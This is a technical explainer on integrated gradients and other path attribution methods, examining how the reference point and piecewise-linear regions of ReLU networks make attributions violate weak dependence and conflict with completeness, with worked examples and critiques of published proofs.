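# Weak dependence in path attribution: how the reference point shapes gradient-based explanations

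## What does a path attribution compute, and why does it need a reference point?

Path attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model, such as an image classifier's score for "dog", by dividing it among the input features. The best known is integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried on image models, language models and a model of molecules. Its formula goes back to 1974 work by the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and economists use it to share the cost of a joint project among its participants.

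A path attribution produces an attribution map (or saliency map), which gives each input feature a score for how much it mattered to the output. The features are usually pixels in an image and words in a sentence. To compute the scores, the method compares the input x with a second input x′, called the reference point or baseline, which usually represents the absence of the features. Someone has to choose x′, and the scores depend on that choice.

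### From the gradient to an integral

The simplest attribution map needs no reference point at all. It is the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes when one feature moves slightly and the others stay put. For a linear model w·x + b the gradient is just the weights w, which practitioners inspect anyway. For a neural network it varies from place to place. Take the function

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5),

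where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At (2, 1) the bracket equals 0.5, the ReLU term is active, and the gradient is (3, 1). At (1, 1) the bracket is negative, the term drops out, and the gradient is (1, 3). So x1 is the more influential feature at one input and x2 at the other. A gradient measures local sensitivity and nothing else.

That is also its weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for an output of 1. The name for this is saturation. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 2 removes the problem: the gradient is 1 over the first half of the way and 0 over the second half, its average is 1/2, and 1/2 times the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1. (Starting at 1.5 would give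 0 again, since the whole trip would then lie on the flat part.)

With several features there are many ways to travel from x′ to x. Let γ(α) be a path that begins at x′ when α = 0 and arrives at x when α = 1. The general path attribution gives feature i the score

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γ′ᵢ(α) dα.

Each small step along the path moves feature i a little, and the gradient converts that movement into a change in the output; the integral adds up these changes. IG uses the straight line γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′). Feature i then moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which comes out of the integral:

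IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The first factor is the displacement, the difference between the feature's value and its reference value. The second is the average gradient along the line. Both depend on the reference point x′. A feature whose value equals its reference value has zero displacement, so its score is zero however steep the gradient.

For f at the input (2, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference, the line passes through the points (2α, α). The ReLU term becomes active at α = 0.5, so the gradient is (1, 3) for the first half of the line and (3, 1) for the second. Multiplying the average gradient, (2, 2), by the displacement, (2, 1), coordinate by coordinate gives the scores (4, 2). For real networks, software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the true value,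 though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model.

### Completeness

The scores (4, 2) sum to 6, and f(2, 1) − f(0, 0) is also 6. This is completeness: the scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′). It follows from the chain rule. Write g(α) = f(γ(α)) for the output as one travels along the path. Then

g′(α) = Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γ′ᵢ(α).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores.

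The argument doesn't require the path to be a straight line. As a result, the total depends only on the endpoints, while the split among features depends on the path, a point Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. In the example, raising x1 from 0 to 2 and then raising x2 gives scores of (5, 1). Raising x2 first gives (3, 3), which also sums to 6.

IG requires the partial derivatives to exist almost everywhere on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that the model be differentiable almost everywhere in input space, which is slightly too weak. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, consider max(x1, x2) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The function meets the weaker condition, but the whole line lies on its crease, where the partial derivatives do not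 exist, so IG is undefined. The crease of f is the line x1 − x2 = 0.5, so a straight path runs along it only if both endpoints lie on it.

Completeness also helps IG handle saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues reason that if the input differs from the reference in only one feature and the outputs differ, completeness assigns the output difference to that feature. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that this holds for IG because the unchanged features have zero displacement, so they receive no attribution. Another method could satisfy completeness and still credit a feature that didn't change.

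Not everyone agrees that an explanation should be complete. Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a check that the attribution is comprehensive, which is valuable when the numeric value of the model's score matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. A commenter on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post defending IG for work on the inner layers of networks, doubted that anyone needs completeness or can get it in a sensible way. Someone replied, without being very confident, that scores without some bound of this kind hardly count as attributions.

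### Friedman's theorem and the axioms behind it

Completeness alone permits almost anything, including giving the whole difference to the first feature. The case for path attributions rests on combining it with other axioms:

- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on scores zero.
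- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues state that only path methods satisfy these three together with completeness, and credit the result to Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004).

Friedman worked in a narrower setting, the usual cost-sharing model, which Moulin and Vohra (2003) describe in *Characterization of additive cost sharing methods*. Each agent i demands a quantity xᵢ of a good, meeting all the demands costs C(x), and a method divides that cost among the agents. Costs never fall when demand rises, zero demand costs nothing, and no agent pays a negative amount. A path method raises the demands gradually from zero to x and charges each increment of cost to the agent whose demand has just grown. In an earlier working paper, Friedman showed that every additive method satisfying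 the dummy axiom is a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many.

The dummy axiom expresses the idea that nobody should pay for costs they did not cause. Moulin and Vohra contrast it with the rival principle of charging equal demands equally, as postal services do when a letter to a remote village costs the same as one across town. Splitting the bill in proportion to demand is additive and covers the full cost, but the dummy axiom rules it out.

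The theorem, as Sundararajan and colleagues stated it, does not hold for neural networks. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so scores must be allowed to be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the four axioms then allow winding paths, on which some feature moves past its target and comes back. No average of monotone paths, on which every feature moves in one direction only, reproduces the scores from such a path. They therefore add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if moving features from the reference towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth models, the methods that satisfy all five axioms are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The result extends to ReLU networks wherever the scores exist and the paths do not run along kinks. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether averages of arbitrary paths, including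 winding ones, cover every method that the original four axioms allow.

Even the repaired theorem only narrows the choice to a family of methods. For min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), IG gives all the credit to x1, while averaging over the two paths that change one feature at a time gives 1/2 to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". They argue for the straight line by appealing to symmetry, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later supplied corrected sets of axioms that single it out. None of this determines the reference x′, which is fixed in advance in every version of the theorem.

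### What the reference point stands for

In cost sharing, a fixed reference is harmless. Zero demand is a real situation in which nobody has ordered anything and the cost is zero, so there is no need to choose a reference.

Sundararajan and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning through an analogy with blame. When people blame an event on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause, and the reference input represents that absence. Sundararajan and colleagues believed most networks have a natural reference input for which the prediction is neutral. They recommended the black image for object recognition and the all-zero embedding for text, where an embedding is the list of numbers that encodes a word.

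They set two conditions for the reference. The model's score there should be near zero, so that the attributions divide up f(x) itself instead of a difference between two outputs. The reference should also carry no signal, because a near-zero score is not enough on its own. An adversary can alter a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that the network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the reference, the attribution map would contain artefacts from it.

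The analogy with zero demand is weaker than the shared formula suggests, because a network may have no input that means "no features here". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that the all-zero embedding is not a valid text input, but defends using it because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In images, a black pixel may itself be part of a feature, such as a blackbird. Others treat the reference more modestly, as an answer to the question "Compared to what?", as Sarpong and Commey put it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that an explicit reference can then be an advantage, since it makes the question clear. It also warns that a common choice, the average state of a physical system, may be a state the system never enters. Apollo Research considered both zero and the dataset average for the inner layers of networks and reported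 having no principled way to choose between them.

### Linear regions and the constants in them

How much the reference matters depends on the shape of the function between x′ and x. For ReLU networks that shape is simple, because they are piecewise linear. A ReLU unit adds a constant called the bias to a weighted sum of its inputs, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, each of them passes on its sum and the others contribute nothing, so the whole network computes a single function w·x + b. A different on/off pattern generally gives a different w and b.

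The inputs that share a pattern form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. A first-layer unit is on when x satisfies a linear inequality. Once the states of the first layer are fixed, the sum entering a second-layer unit is also a linear function of x plus a constant, so its state gives another linear inequality in x, and the same holds for each later layer. Each inequality defines a half-space, and an intersection of half-spaces is always convex. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) work through an example with two layers of three units in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. When the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off, the conditions reduce to x1 > 0 and x2 > x1, and the network outputs −x1 on that wedge.

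A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the model applies the same w and b. It may include inputs with different on/off patterns, and then it need not be convex. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) complain that much of the literature ignores the distinction between a linear region and a set of inputs that share one pattern. The network of Stargalla and colleagues has a non-convex region. It outputs −x2 wherever x2 is less than the larger of 0 and x1. The points (−3, −1) and (3, 2) both lie in that region, but at their midpoint, (0, 0.5), the network outputs 0 and not −0.5. Stargalla and colleagues count six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) ties each region to a single pattern, which makes it convex. Hanin and Rolnick show that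 the two notions nearly coincide for typical weights, and in the example f they coincide exactly. The line x1 − x2 = 0.5 separates two half-planes, one with w = (1, 3) and b = 0, the other with w = (3, 1) and b = −1.

That −1 comes from the bias of −0.5 inside the ReLU, doubled by the factor in front, and it does not appear in the gradient. At (2, 1), multiplying the gradient by the input and summing therefore gives 3·2 + 1·1 = 7, one more than the output of 6. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) show in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that a ReLU network without biases has no such gap. In such a network, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, and f(x) equals the gradient times the input exactly. With biases, part of the output comes from constants that belong to no feature. In the saturation example, the whole output beyond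 x = 1 comes from such a constant, since w = 0 and b = 1 there. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore attribute that output to the bias and use no reference point. They also observe that in practical networks the implicit constants, such as the running averages in normalisation layers, are often much larger than the explicit biases.

The gradient is the same at every input in a linear region. IG averages the gradients of all the regions that the line from x′ to the input crosses, weighted by the length of the line in each, and then multiplies this average by the displacement from x′ to the input. Its scores can therefore vary between inputs in the same region, which violates the requirement that Srinivas and Fleuret call weak dependence.

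## What is weak dependence, and how do integrated gradients break it?

Anyone who explains a linear model w·x + b by listing its weights gives the same explanation for every input. Srinivas and Fleuret extend this practice to piecewise-linear models. Suppose that

f(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ for every x in Uᵢ,

where U₁, …, Uₙ are open connected sets. An attribution map satisfies weak dependence if, inside each Uᵢ, it is the same for every input and depends only on wᵢ and bᵢ. The name describes how the map depends on the input: x matters only because it determines the region. So neither the position of x within its region nor anything the model does in other regions may affect the map. IG scores depend on both.

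Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) use "weak dependence" differently in *Rethinking interpretation*, a paper on input-agnostic saliency. There it means that a saliency map doesn't change when the classifier behaves quite differently.

### Methods that meet it, and input invariance

The plain gradient meets the definition because it equals wᵢ everywhere in Uᵢ. Srinivas and Fleuret also list guided backpropagation and deconvolution as methods that meet it. Both send a signal backwards from the output to the pixels, as when computing a gradient, but they change the rule at the ReLU units. Guided backpropagation, for instance, discards any negative signal that arrives at a unit.

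The claim needs a qualification for guided backpropagation, whose maps depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. One network can compute 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) with a single unit of output weight 2, and another with two identical units of output weights 3 and −1. Where x1 exceeds x2, both networks have the gradient (2, −2). Guided backpropagation gives (2, −2) for the first but (3, −3) for the second, because it discards the −1. So w and b alone do not determine the map. The map does stay constant as long as the same units are on, so it is constant in a linear region that has only one on/off pattern.

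Srinivas and Fleuret present weak dependence as a looser version of input invariance, a property that Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. Srinivas and Fleuret read input invariance as requiring separate regions with equal w and b to have the same map, whereas weak dependence lets each region have its own rule for turning w and b into scores. For example, consider a function of one variable that is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and stays there. Both flat ends have w = 0 and b = 0, but weak dependence allows them to have different maps.

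Kindermans and colleagues, however, test a definition that compares two networks rather than two regions of one network. They add a constant to the inputs, adjust the biases so that the outputs stay the same, and require the same map for matching inputs. The plain gradient satisfies both this property and weak dependence, but neither property implies the other. If the shift is uniform and the reference is the black image, which shifts along with the data, IG passes their test but breaks weak dependence. Conversely, a map computed from b can satisfy weak dependence but fail their test, because b changes when the inputs shift.

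### Srinivas and Fleuret's example

Srinivas and Fleuret derive IG's failure from a general impossibility result, but they also illustrate it with a small function:

- h(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2 if x1 and x2 are both at most 1,
- h(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + x2 if both are greater than 1,
- h(x1, x2) = 0 otherwise.

The reference is (0, 0). For an input (t, t) with t greater than 1, the line from the reference to the input crosses from one linear piece of the function to another at (1, 1). Up to that point, each feature moves by 1 and the gradient is (1, 3), so the scores are 1 and 3. Over the rest of the line, each feature moves by t − 1 and the gradient is (3, 1), which adds 3(t − 1) to the first score and t − 1 to the second. The IG scores are therefore (3t − 2, t + 2).

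At (1.5, 1.5) this gives scores of (2.5, 3.5), so x2 appears more important. At (2, 2) the scores are equal, (4, 4), and at the input (4, 4) they are (10, 6), so x1 appears much more important. The weights are (3, 1) at all three inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret call the scores at (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2) counter-intuitive, because the output there is clearly more sensitive to x1.

The arithmetic is right, but no ReLU network computes this function. Its value jumps from 0 at (1.5, 1) to 5.51 at (1.5, 1.01). Weighted sums and ReLUs are continuous, so a network built from them can't jump like this. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) also includes continuity in what it describes as the standard definition of "piecewise linear".

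The three inputs avoid the problem because the diagonal passes through (1, 1), the only point where the two non-zero pieces meet, and both equal 4 there. But the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1.5) crosses the area where h is 0. IG then gives (3, 2.75), a total of 5.75, while the output rises by 7.5. The gradient doesn't capture the jumps, so completeness fails too. This makes h an awkward example of a conflict between completeness and weak dependence.

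Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, reuse the example with the pieces x1 + 4·x2 + 1 and 4·x1 + x2 + 2. They report IG scores of (3.5, 6.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (20, 19) at (4, 4), but the IG formula they give yields (3, 4.5) and (13, 7). Their qualitative point still holds, because x2 scores higher at the first point and x1 at the second. Their function jumps from 6 to 7 at (1, 1).

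### The same reversal in a continuous function

The function from the previous section,

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5),

has the same two sets of weights, one on each side of its crease, and no jumps.

The inputs (2, 1) and (1.5, 0.9) both lie in the region with gradient (3, 1), so weak dependence requires them to have the same map. From the reference (0, 0), IG gives (4, 2) at the first input and (2.0, 2.4) at the second, so it ranks x1 as more important at the first and x2 at the second.

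The reversal comes from the part of the line that lies in the other region. The line to (1.5, 0.9) passes through the points (1.5α, 0.9α), where x1 − x2 is 0.6α and reaches 0.5 only at α = 5/6. So the gradient is (1, 3) for the first five sixths of the line and (3, 1) for the last sixth, averaging (4/3, 8/3). Multiplying by the displacement (1.5, 0.9) gives (2.0, 2.4). The line to (2, 1) crosses the crease halfway, so x2 has less of an advantage there.

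| Input | Gradient at the input | Share of the line with gradient (1, 3) | Average gradient | IG scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.9) | (3, 1) | 5/6 | (1.33, 2.67) | (2.0, 2.4) |
| (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 1/2 | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 1/4 | (2.5, 1.5) | (7.5, 1.5) |

For any input in the region with gradient (3, 1), the share of the line that lies across the crease from the input is 0.5/(x1 − x2). When the input is just past the crease, that share is nearly 1, so the scores mostly reflect the weights of a region the input is not in. With x2 fixed at 1, for example, the gradient switches to (3, 1) as soon as x1 passes 1.5, but IG gives x2 the higher score until x1 reaches 5/3.

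Displacement also breaks weak dependence, even when the line never leaves the region. Without the −0.5 in f, the crease would pass through the reference point, and IG would give (6, 1) at (2, 1) and (4.5, 0.9) at (1.5, 0.9). The scores would still differ, but their order would not reverse. Displacement can reverse the order even in a linear model, which has only one region. With weights (3, 1) and reference (0, 0), IG gives (3, 4) at the input (1, 4) and (12, 1) at (4, 1). However, displacement can't explain the reversal in f, because x1 has moved further from its reference value than x2 has at both inputs.

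Dropping the displacement and reporting only the average gradient does not restore weak dependence. In the table, the average gradient is (1.33, 2.67) at one input and (2, 2) at another in the same region. It does remove a different effect of the displacement, which is that a feature can rank high simply because its value is far from the reference. For this reason, *Beyond Attention* (2026) reports the average gradient alongside the full IG scores for a neural network that detects inflammatory bowel disease from the abundance of gut microbes. Without the displacement, however, the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

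### Error or correct accounting?

Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose they want to know which feature to change to raise the output from its value at (1.5, 0.9). Raising x1 by 0.1 adds 0.3, and raising x2 by 0.1 adds 0.1. A user who followed the IG scores would wrongly pick x2.

We can also explain how the output rose from 0 at the reference to 4.4 at the input by adding up each feature's contribution along the line. The output rises by 3.5 before the line meets the crease at (1.25, 0.75), and x2 accounts for 2.25 of that. The rest of the line adds only 0.9, of which x1 accounts for 0.75. The totals are 2.0 for x1 and 2.4 for x2, which are exactly the IG attributions. Ranking the features by their weights at the endpoint would put x1 first, even though x2 contributed more to the rise.

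The attribution scores depend on the chosen reference and path. If x1 rises to 1.5 before x2 changes, the scores are (3.5, 0.9), and x1 scores much higher than x2. The scores for the straight line are correct for that line, but x2 scores higher than x1 there partly because of the choice of path.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) separate the two questions in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Local attribution describes how the output responds to very small changes around the input. Global attribution describes a feature's effect on the output relative to a reference. Their example is a model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. Each extra dollar is worth far more in x2. But if someone has put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, then x1 contributes $105,000 of the final capital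 and x2 only $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the latter, a slip that its own total of $115,000 exposes.)

When a model is linear, the global attribution methods that Ancona and colleagues study all agree with one another, but local and global attribution can still disagree. They write that the two converge only when the model is linear, yet their own linear example gives opposite local and global rankings.

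Srinivas and Fleuret use the same terms, treating weak dependence as a minimal form of local importance and completeness as a minimal form of global importance. They find it counter-intuitive that the two usually identify different features as important in practical networks. In the investment example, this difference looks quite ordinary. Both answers are valid, and the difference can't come from a second region because the model has only one.

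*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) sides more firmly with the global question. It considers plain gradients and guided backpropagation unsuitable for explaining what a feature contributed to an individual prediction. In its regression example, the gradient assigned a score of about 1 to each feature with a linear effect, whatever the feature's value. That score is the right slope, but it does not show whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction.

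A test with known answers supports keeping the questions apart. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* trained a ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three variables. Its known equations give the true sensitivities, and the scores IG would produce if it used them in place of the network's gradient. The network's gradients agreed best with the true sensitivities, and its IG scores agreed best with the IG scores calculated from the equations. Across the methods tested, leaving out one outlier, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching calculation and only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one, so IG was not a noisy estimate of sensitivity.

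IG can be misleading when used to answer the local question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, the gradient reliably reveals whether the output is sensitive to a feature. For complete and linear methods such as IG, however, no test based on the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing, provided that the possible models include all piecewise-linear functions and the reference is not too close to the input. This is because models that behave identically around an input can receive different scores, and models that behave differently there can receive the same scores. For example, the linear model 3·x1 + x2 − 1 is identical to the running function f around (2, 1), but IG from (0, 0) gives (6, 1) for the linear model and (4, 2) for f.

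This is a worst-case result that may not apply to trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all, over changes of up to 10% of the feature's range in either direction. On simple tabular data, gradients could outperform IG. On images, every method they tried, including gradients, performed close to random guessing. A map that satisfies weak dependence correctly describes the model in the input's own region, but in an image model a 10% change may already move the input outside that region.

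## Can an explanation be both weakly dependent and complete?

IG satisfies completeness but not weak dependence, and the plain gradient does the opposite. Srinivas and Fleuret's Proposition 1 states that a saliency map for piecewise-linear functions cannot have both properties "in general". However, the proposition concerns a much looser kind of completeness than the one IG satisfies, and its proof needs an assumption that the paper does not state. Ordinary completeness does conflict with weak dependence, but for a different reason and with a shorter proof.

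### The broad sense of completeness

Ordinary completeness fixes the sum of the scores. Srinivas and Fleuret require only that someone who has the map and the input could work out the model's output. A map S(x) is complete in this broad sense if there is a function φ such that

φ(S(x), x) = f(x) for all f and x.

A second version brings in a reference point x′ and its own map S₀(x′):

φ(S(x), S₀(x′), x, x′) = f(x) − f(x′) for all f, x and x′.

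IG satisfies the second version, since φ can add up the scores. Any other method that is complete in the ordinary sense also satisfies it, so a proof that a weakly dependent explanation can't be complete in the broad sense would also rule out the ordinary sense.

The words "for all f" require a single φ to work for every model. If each model could have its own φ, φ could contain a copy of the model and hardly use the map. The supplementary proof restates the definition without those words but relies on them.

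### The proof and its missing assumption

Suppose the model has D input features. Inside a linear region U, it computes w·x + b, so D + 1 numbers (D weights and one constant) describe it there. Under weak dependence, the map on U depends only on those numbers, so some rule must turn them into D scores.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the rule is many-to-one, so two different pieces, (w, b) and (v, c), share the same map S. Any weights and constant can occur on U, even if the model must be continuous, because adding a linear function to the whole model can turn the piece on U into any other without moving the boundaries between pieces. By completeness, φ(S, x) must equal both w·x + b and v·x + c at every x in U. Since U is open, it contains a small ball, and two linear functions that agree throughout a ball have the same weights and constant. The two pieces must therefore be the same,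 which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

When the map is the gradient, the functions x1 and x1 + 5 are a suitable pair. Both have the gradient (1, 0) everywhere, but at the input (2, 1) their outputs are 2 and 7. No φ can return both numbers from the same map and input.

The counting step fails because D + 1 real numbers can be encoded in D without loss. For example, with one feature, w = 3.14 and b = 2.71, interleaving the digits gives the single score 32.1741. Reading every other digit recovers w, and the remaining digits give b. With some conventions for minus signs and endless decimals, this works for all real numbers. With more features, the first score can encode both w₁ and b while the others hold the remaining weights. The resulting map is constant on each region and depends only on w and b. It is also complete in the broad sense, because φ can separate the digits and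 compute w·x + b, so Proposition 1 is false as stated.

The claim becomes true if the rule must be continuous in w and b. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a standard result in topology, states that a continuous function from a sphere in D + 1 dimensions to D-dimensional space takes the same value at some pair of opposite points. Two different pieces must then share a map, and the rest of the proof goes through. The assumption is mild, because a score that jumps after a tiny change in w would be hard to read as a measure of importance. In the digit scheme, for example, raising w from 2.99 to 3.00 moves the score from 22.9791 to 32.0701.

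The second part of the proof, for completeness with a reference, also needs care. Here Srinivas and Fleuret take two functions that share a map at the input and also share one at the reference. They show that the weights must then match in both places, and that the constants must differ by the same amount in both. This last condition, they write, does not hold in general. It does hold for x1 and x1 + 5, since the 5 cancels in f(x) − f(x′), so that pair disproves only the first version. A pair that works leaves the function unchanged around the reference and changes the constant around the input. Compare the running example with a copy whose crease has moved:

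- f(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5)
- g(x1, x2) = x1 + 3·x2 + 2·ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.25)

Both functions have gradient (3, 1) at (2, 1) and (1, 3) at (0, 0), yet from (0, 0) to (2, 1) the output rises by 6 in one and 6.5 in the other. This requires the crease to be in a different place in each function. The published proof keeps the regions fixed, but if a continuous function has only these two regions, its pieces must agree along the crease, so the two gradients determine the difference between the pieces' constants.

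The paper lists two exceptions, which it calls corner cases. In the first, the model has no biases, so all the constants are zero and f(x) = w·x. In the second, the input and the reference lie on the same linear piece, as they always do in a linear model, so the constant cancels and f(x) − f(x′) = w·(x − x′). The gradient is then enough to compute the output in the first case and the difference in the second. These are exceptions only to the broad sense, with the gradient as the map. For 3·x1 + x2, which falls under both exceptions, the gradient scores sum to 4 whatever the output.

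### A shorter argument for ordinary completeness

Fix a reference x′ and suppose that the map is constant on a region, with scores s₁, …, s_D. Completeness requires

s₁ + … + s_D = f(x) − f(x′)

for every x in the region. The left side does not change with x, and neither does f(x′). So f(x) can't change either, and the model must be flat there. Wherever the weights are not all zero, weak dependence and ordinary completeness are incompatible.

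In the running example, the inputs (2, 1) and (1.5, 0.9) are in the same region but have outputs of 6 and 4.4. The sums of their scores must therefore differ by 1.6, whatever the method.

This argument doesn't depend on parameter counts, continuity or biases, and it applies equally to the two exceptional cases. Srinivas and Fleuret blame the limited size of saliency maps, which leave no room for the constant b. That explains the conflict with broad completeness, which their full gradients avoid by adding scores for the biases. The argument here points to a different cause, because scores that stay constant within a region have a constant sum, however many there are.

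On a flat region, the map can be constant and still sum to the right total, but it can't depend only on w and b. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and 1 − 2·ReLU(1 − x) both equal 1 from x = 1 onwards, so both have w = 0 and b = 1 there. With the reference at 0, their outputs at the reference are 0 and −1, so the score at x = 2 must be 1 for the first function and 2 for the second.

Using many references doesn't change the argument as long as their distribution stays fixed. Bilodeau and colleagues define completeness for this case by replacing f(x′) with the average output over the references, which does not depend on x. Suppose half the weight goes to (0, 0), where f is 0, and half to (1, 0), where f is 2. The average is 1, so the scores must sum to 5 at (2, 1) and 3.4 at (1.5, 0.9), and the sums still differ by 1.6. The argument fails only if the reference changes with the input.

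Adding other common axioms leaves even less freedom. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that if a model depends on only one feature, completeness and the dummy axiom (which they call sensitivity) require that feature to receive the whole output difference. If linearity is also required, the scores in a linear model must be wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). So in 3·x1 + x2, each feature's score, and not just the total, must change whenever that feature changes.

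### Contradictions from stronger axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the usual axioms too restrictive and prove three contradictions that arise from strengthening them. They do not assume weak dependence in any of the proofs.

The first concerns removing the reference, so that the scores must sum to f(x) itself. A model that always outputs 5 depends on no feature, so the dummy axiom sets every score to zero, and the scores can't sum to 5. As in Proposition 1, the constant causes the problem, but this proof needs no second function and no counting.

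Another result concerns a local form of the dummy axiom, which requires a feature to score zero at an input if changing that feature has no effect within some fixed distance of the input. The counterexample is a function that is 0 when x1 is negative and 1 otherwise, with a reference where both features are negative. When x1 is far enough above 0, changing either feature has no local effect, so both scores must be zero, but completeness requires them to sum to 1. The proof claims that scores are zero for every input outside a ball around the origin. This is wrong for inputs near the jump, but the proof uses only inputs where the claim holds. No ReLU network has such a jump, but 1 − ReLU(1 − x) leads to the same contradiction at x = 2.

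This is another case of saturation, and it complements the shorter argument above. Weak dependence conflicts with completeness where the function slopes, while the local dummy axiom conflicts with completeness where the function is flat but its value differs from its value at the reference point. Weak dependence does not require zero scores on a flat region, since it allows the map to depend on b.

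The third contradiction comes from "strong symmetry". If swapping two features never changes the output, this axiom requires equal scores for them at every input, even where their values differ. For x1 + x2 at (3, 1) with reference (0, 0), completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom give scores of (3, 1), while strong symmetry and completeness give (2, 2). IG satisfies only a weaker condition, which requires equal scores when the two features' values match each other at both the input and the reference.

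Taimeskhanov and Garreau infer from three such cases that adding or adjusting an axiom "seems to inevitably undermine" the system. Three cases don't support so general a claim. IG satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, as well as implementation invariance and the weaker symmetry condition, so some additions are harmless.

### Same scores, opposite behaviour

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, that complete and linear scores can be no better than random guessing about local behaviour, covers SHAP as well as IG. (SHAP is a family of methods that averages a feature's effect over the orders in which features can join the input.) It relies on models that receive the same scores but behave differently near the input, such as the running function f and

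h(x1, x2) = 7·x1 + 2·x2 − 10·ReLU(x1 − 1).

At (2, 1) both functions output 6, and at (0, 0) both output 0. On the line between these points, the slope of h in x1 is 7 for the first half and −3 for the second. The average slope is 2 and x1 changes by 2, so x1 gets a score of 4. The score of x2 is 2. IG therefore gives (4, 2) for h, the same as for f. But increasing x1 by 0.1 at the input raises f by 0.3 and lowers h by 0.3.

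Now suppose a user sees the scores (4, 2) and has to say whether raising x1 slightly would raise the output. If the user answers "yes" with probability p, the answer is right for f with probability p and right for h with probability 1 − p. The two success rates sum to 1, as they would if the user ignored the scores and tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a decision rule by its worst success rate over all models with one behaviour and its worst over all models with the other. They prove that, for complete and linear methods, these two worst rates can't sum to more than 1.

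One pair such as f and h is enough to produce this result, and the theorem's conditions on the models and the reference ensure that such pairs exist. The theorem describes a worst case, but weak dependence conflicts with ordinary completeness in every model that has a sloping region.

The word "linear" must also mean more than the usual linearity axiom. For example, a method for two features could score x1 by its gradient and give x2 whatever remains of f(x) − f(x′). These scores are complete and linear in the model, yet the score for x1 is exactly the local slope in x1. Unlike IG and SHAP, this method does not always give a feature all the credit for a term that depends only on that feature.

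That property allows changes to f far from the input to move the scores by any amount. For example, adding k·ReLU(1 − x1) to f changes nothing where x1 is at least 1, and the weights and constant in the input's region stay the same. But it lowers the IG score of x1 at (2, 1) from 4 to 4 − k, however large k is. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore note that complete and linear methods cannot even be "close" to weakly dependent.

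The theorem is about what users can infer from scores, but later papers have described it loosely. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it shows that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist", but some methods, including IG, have both properties. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

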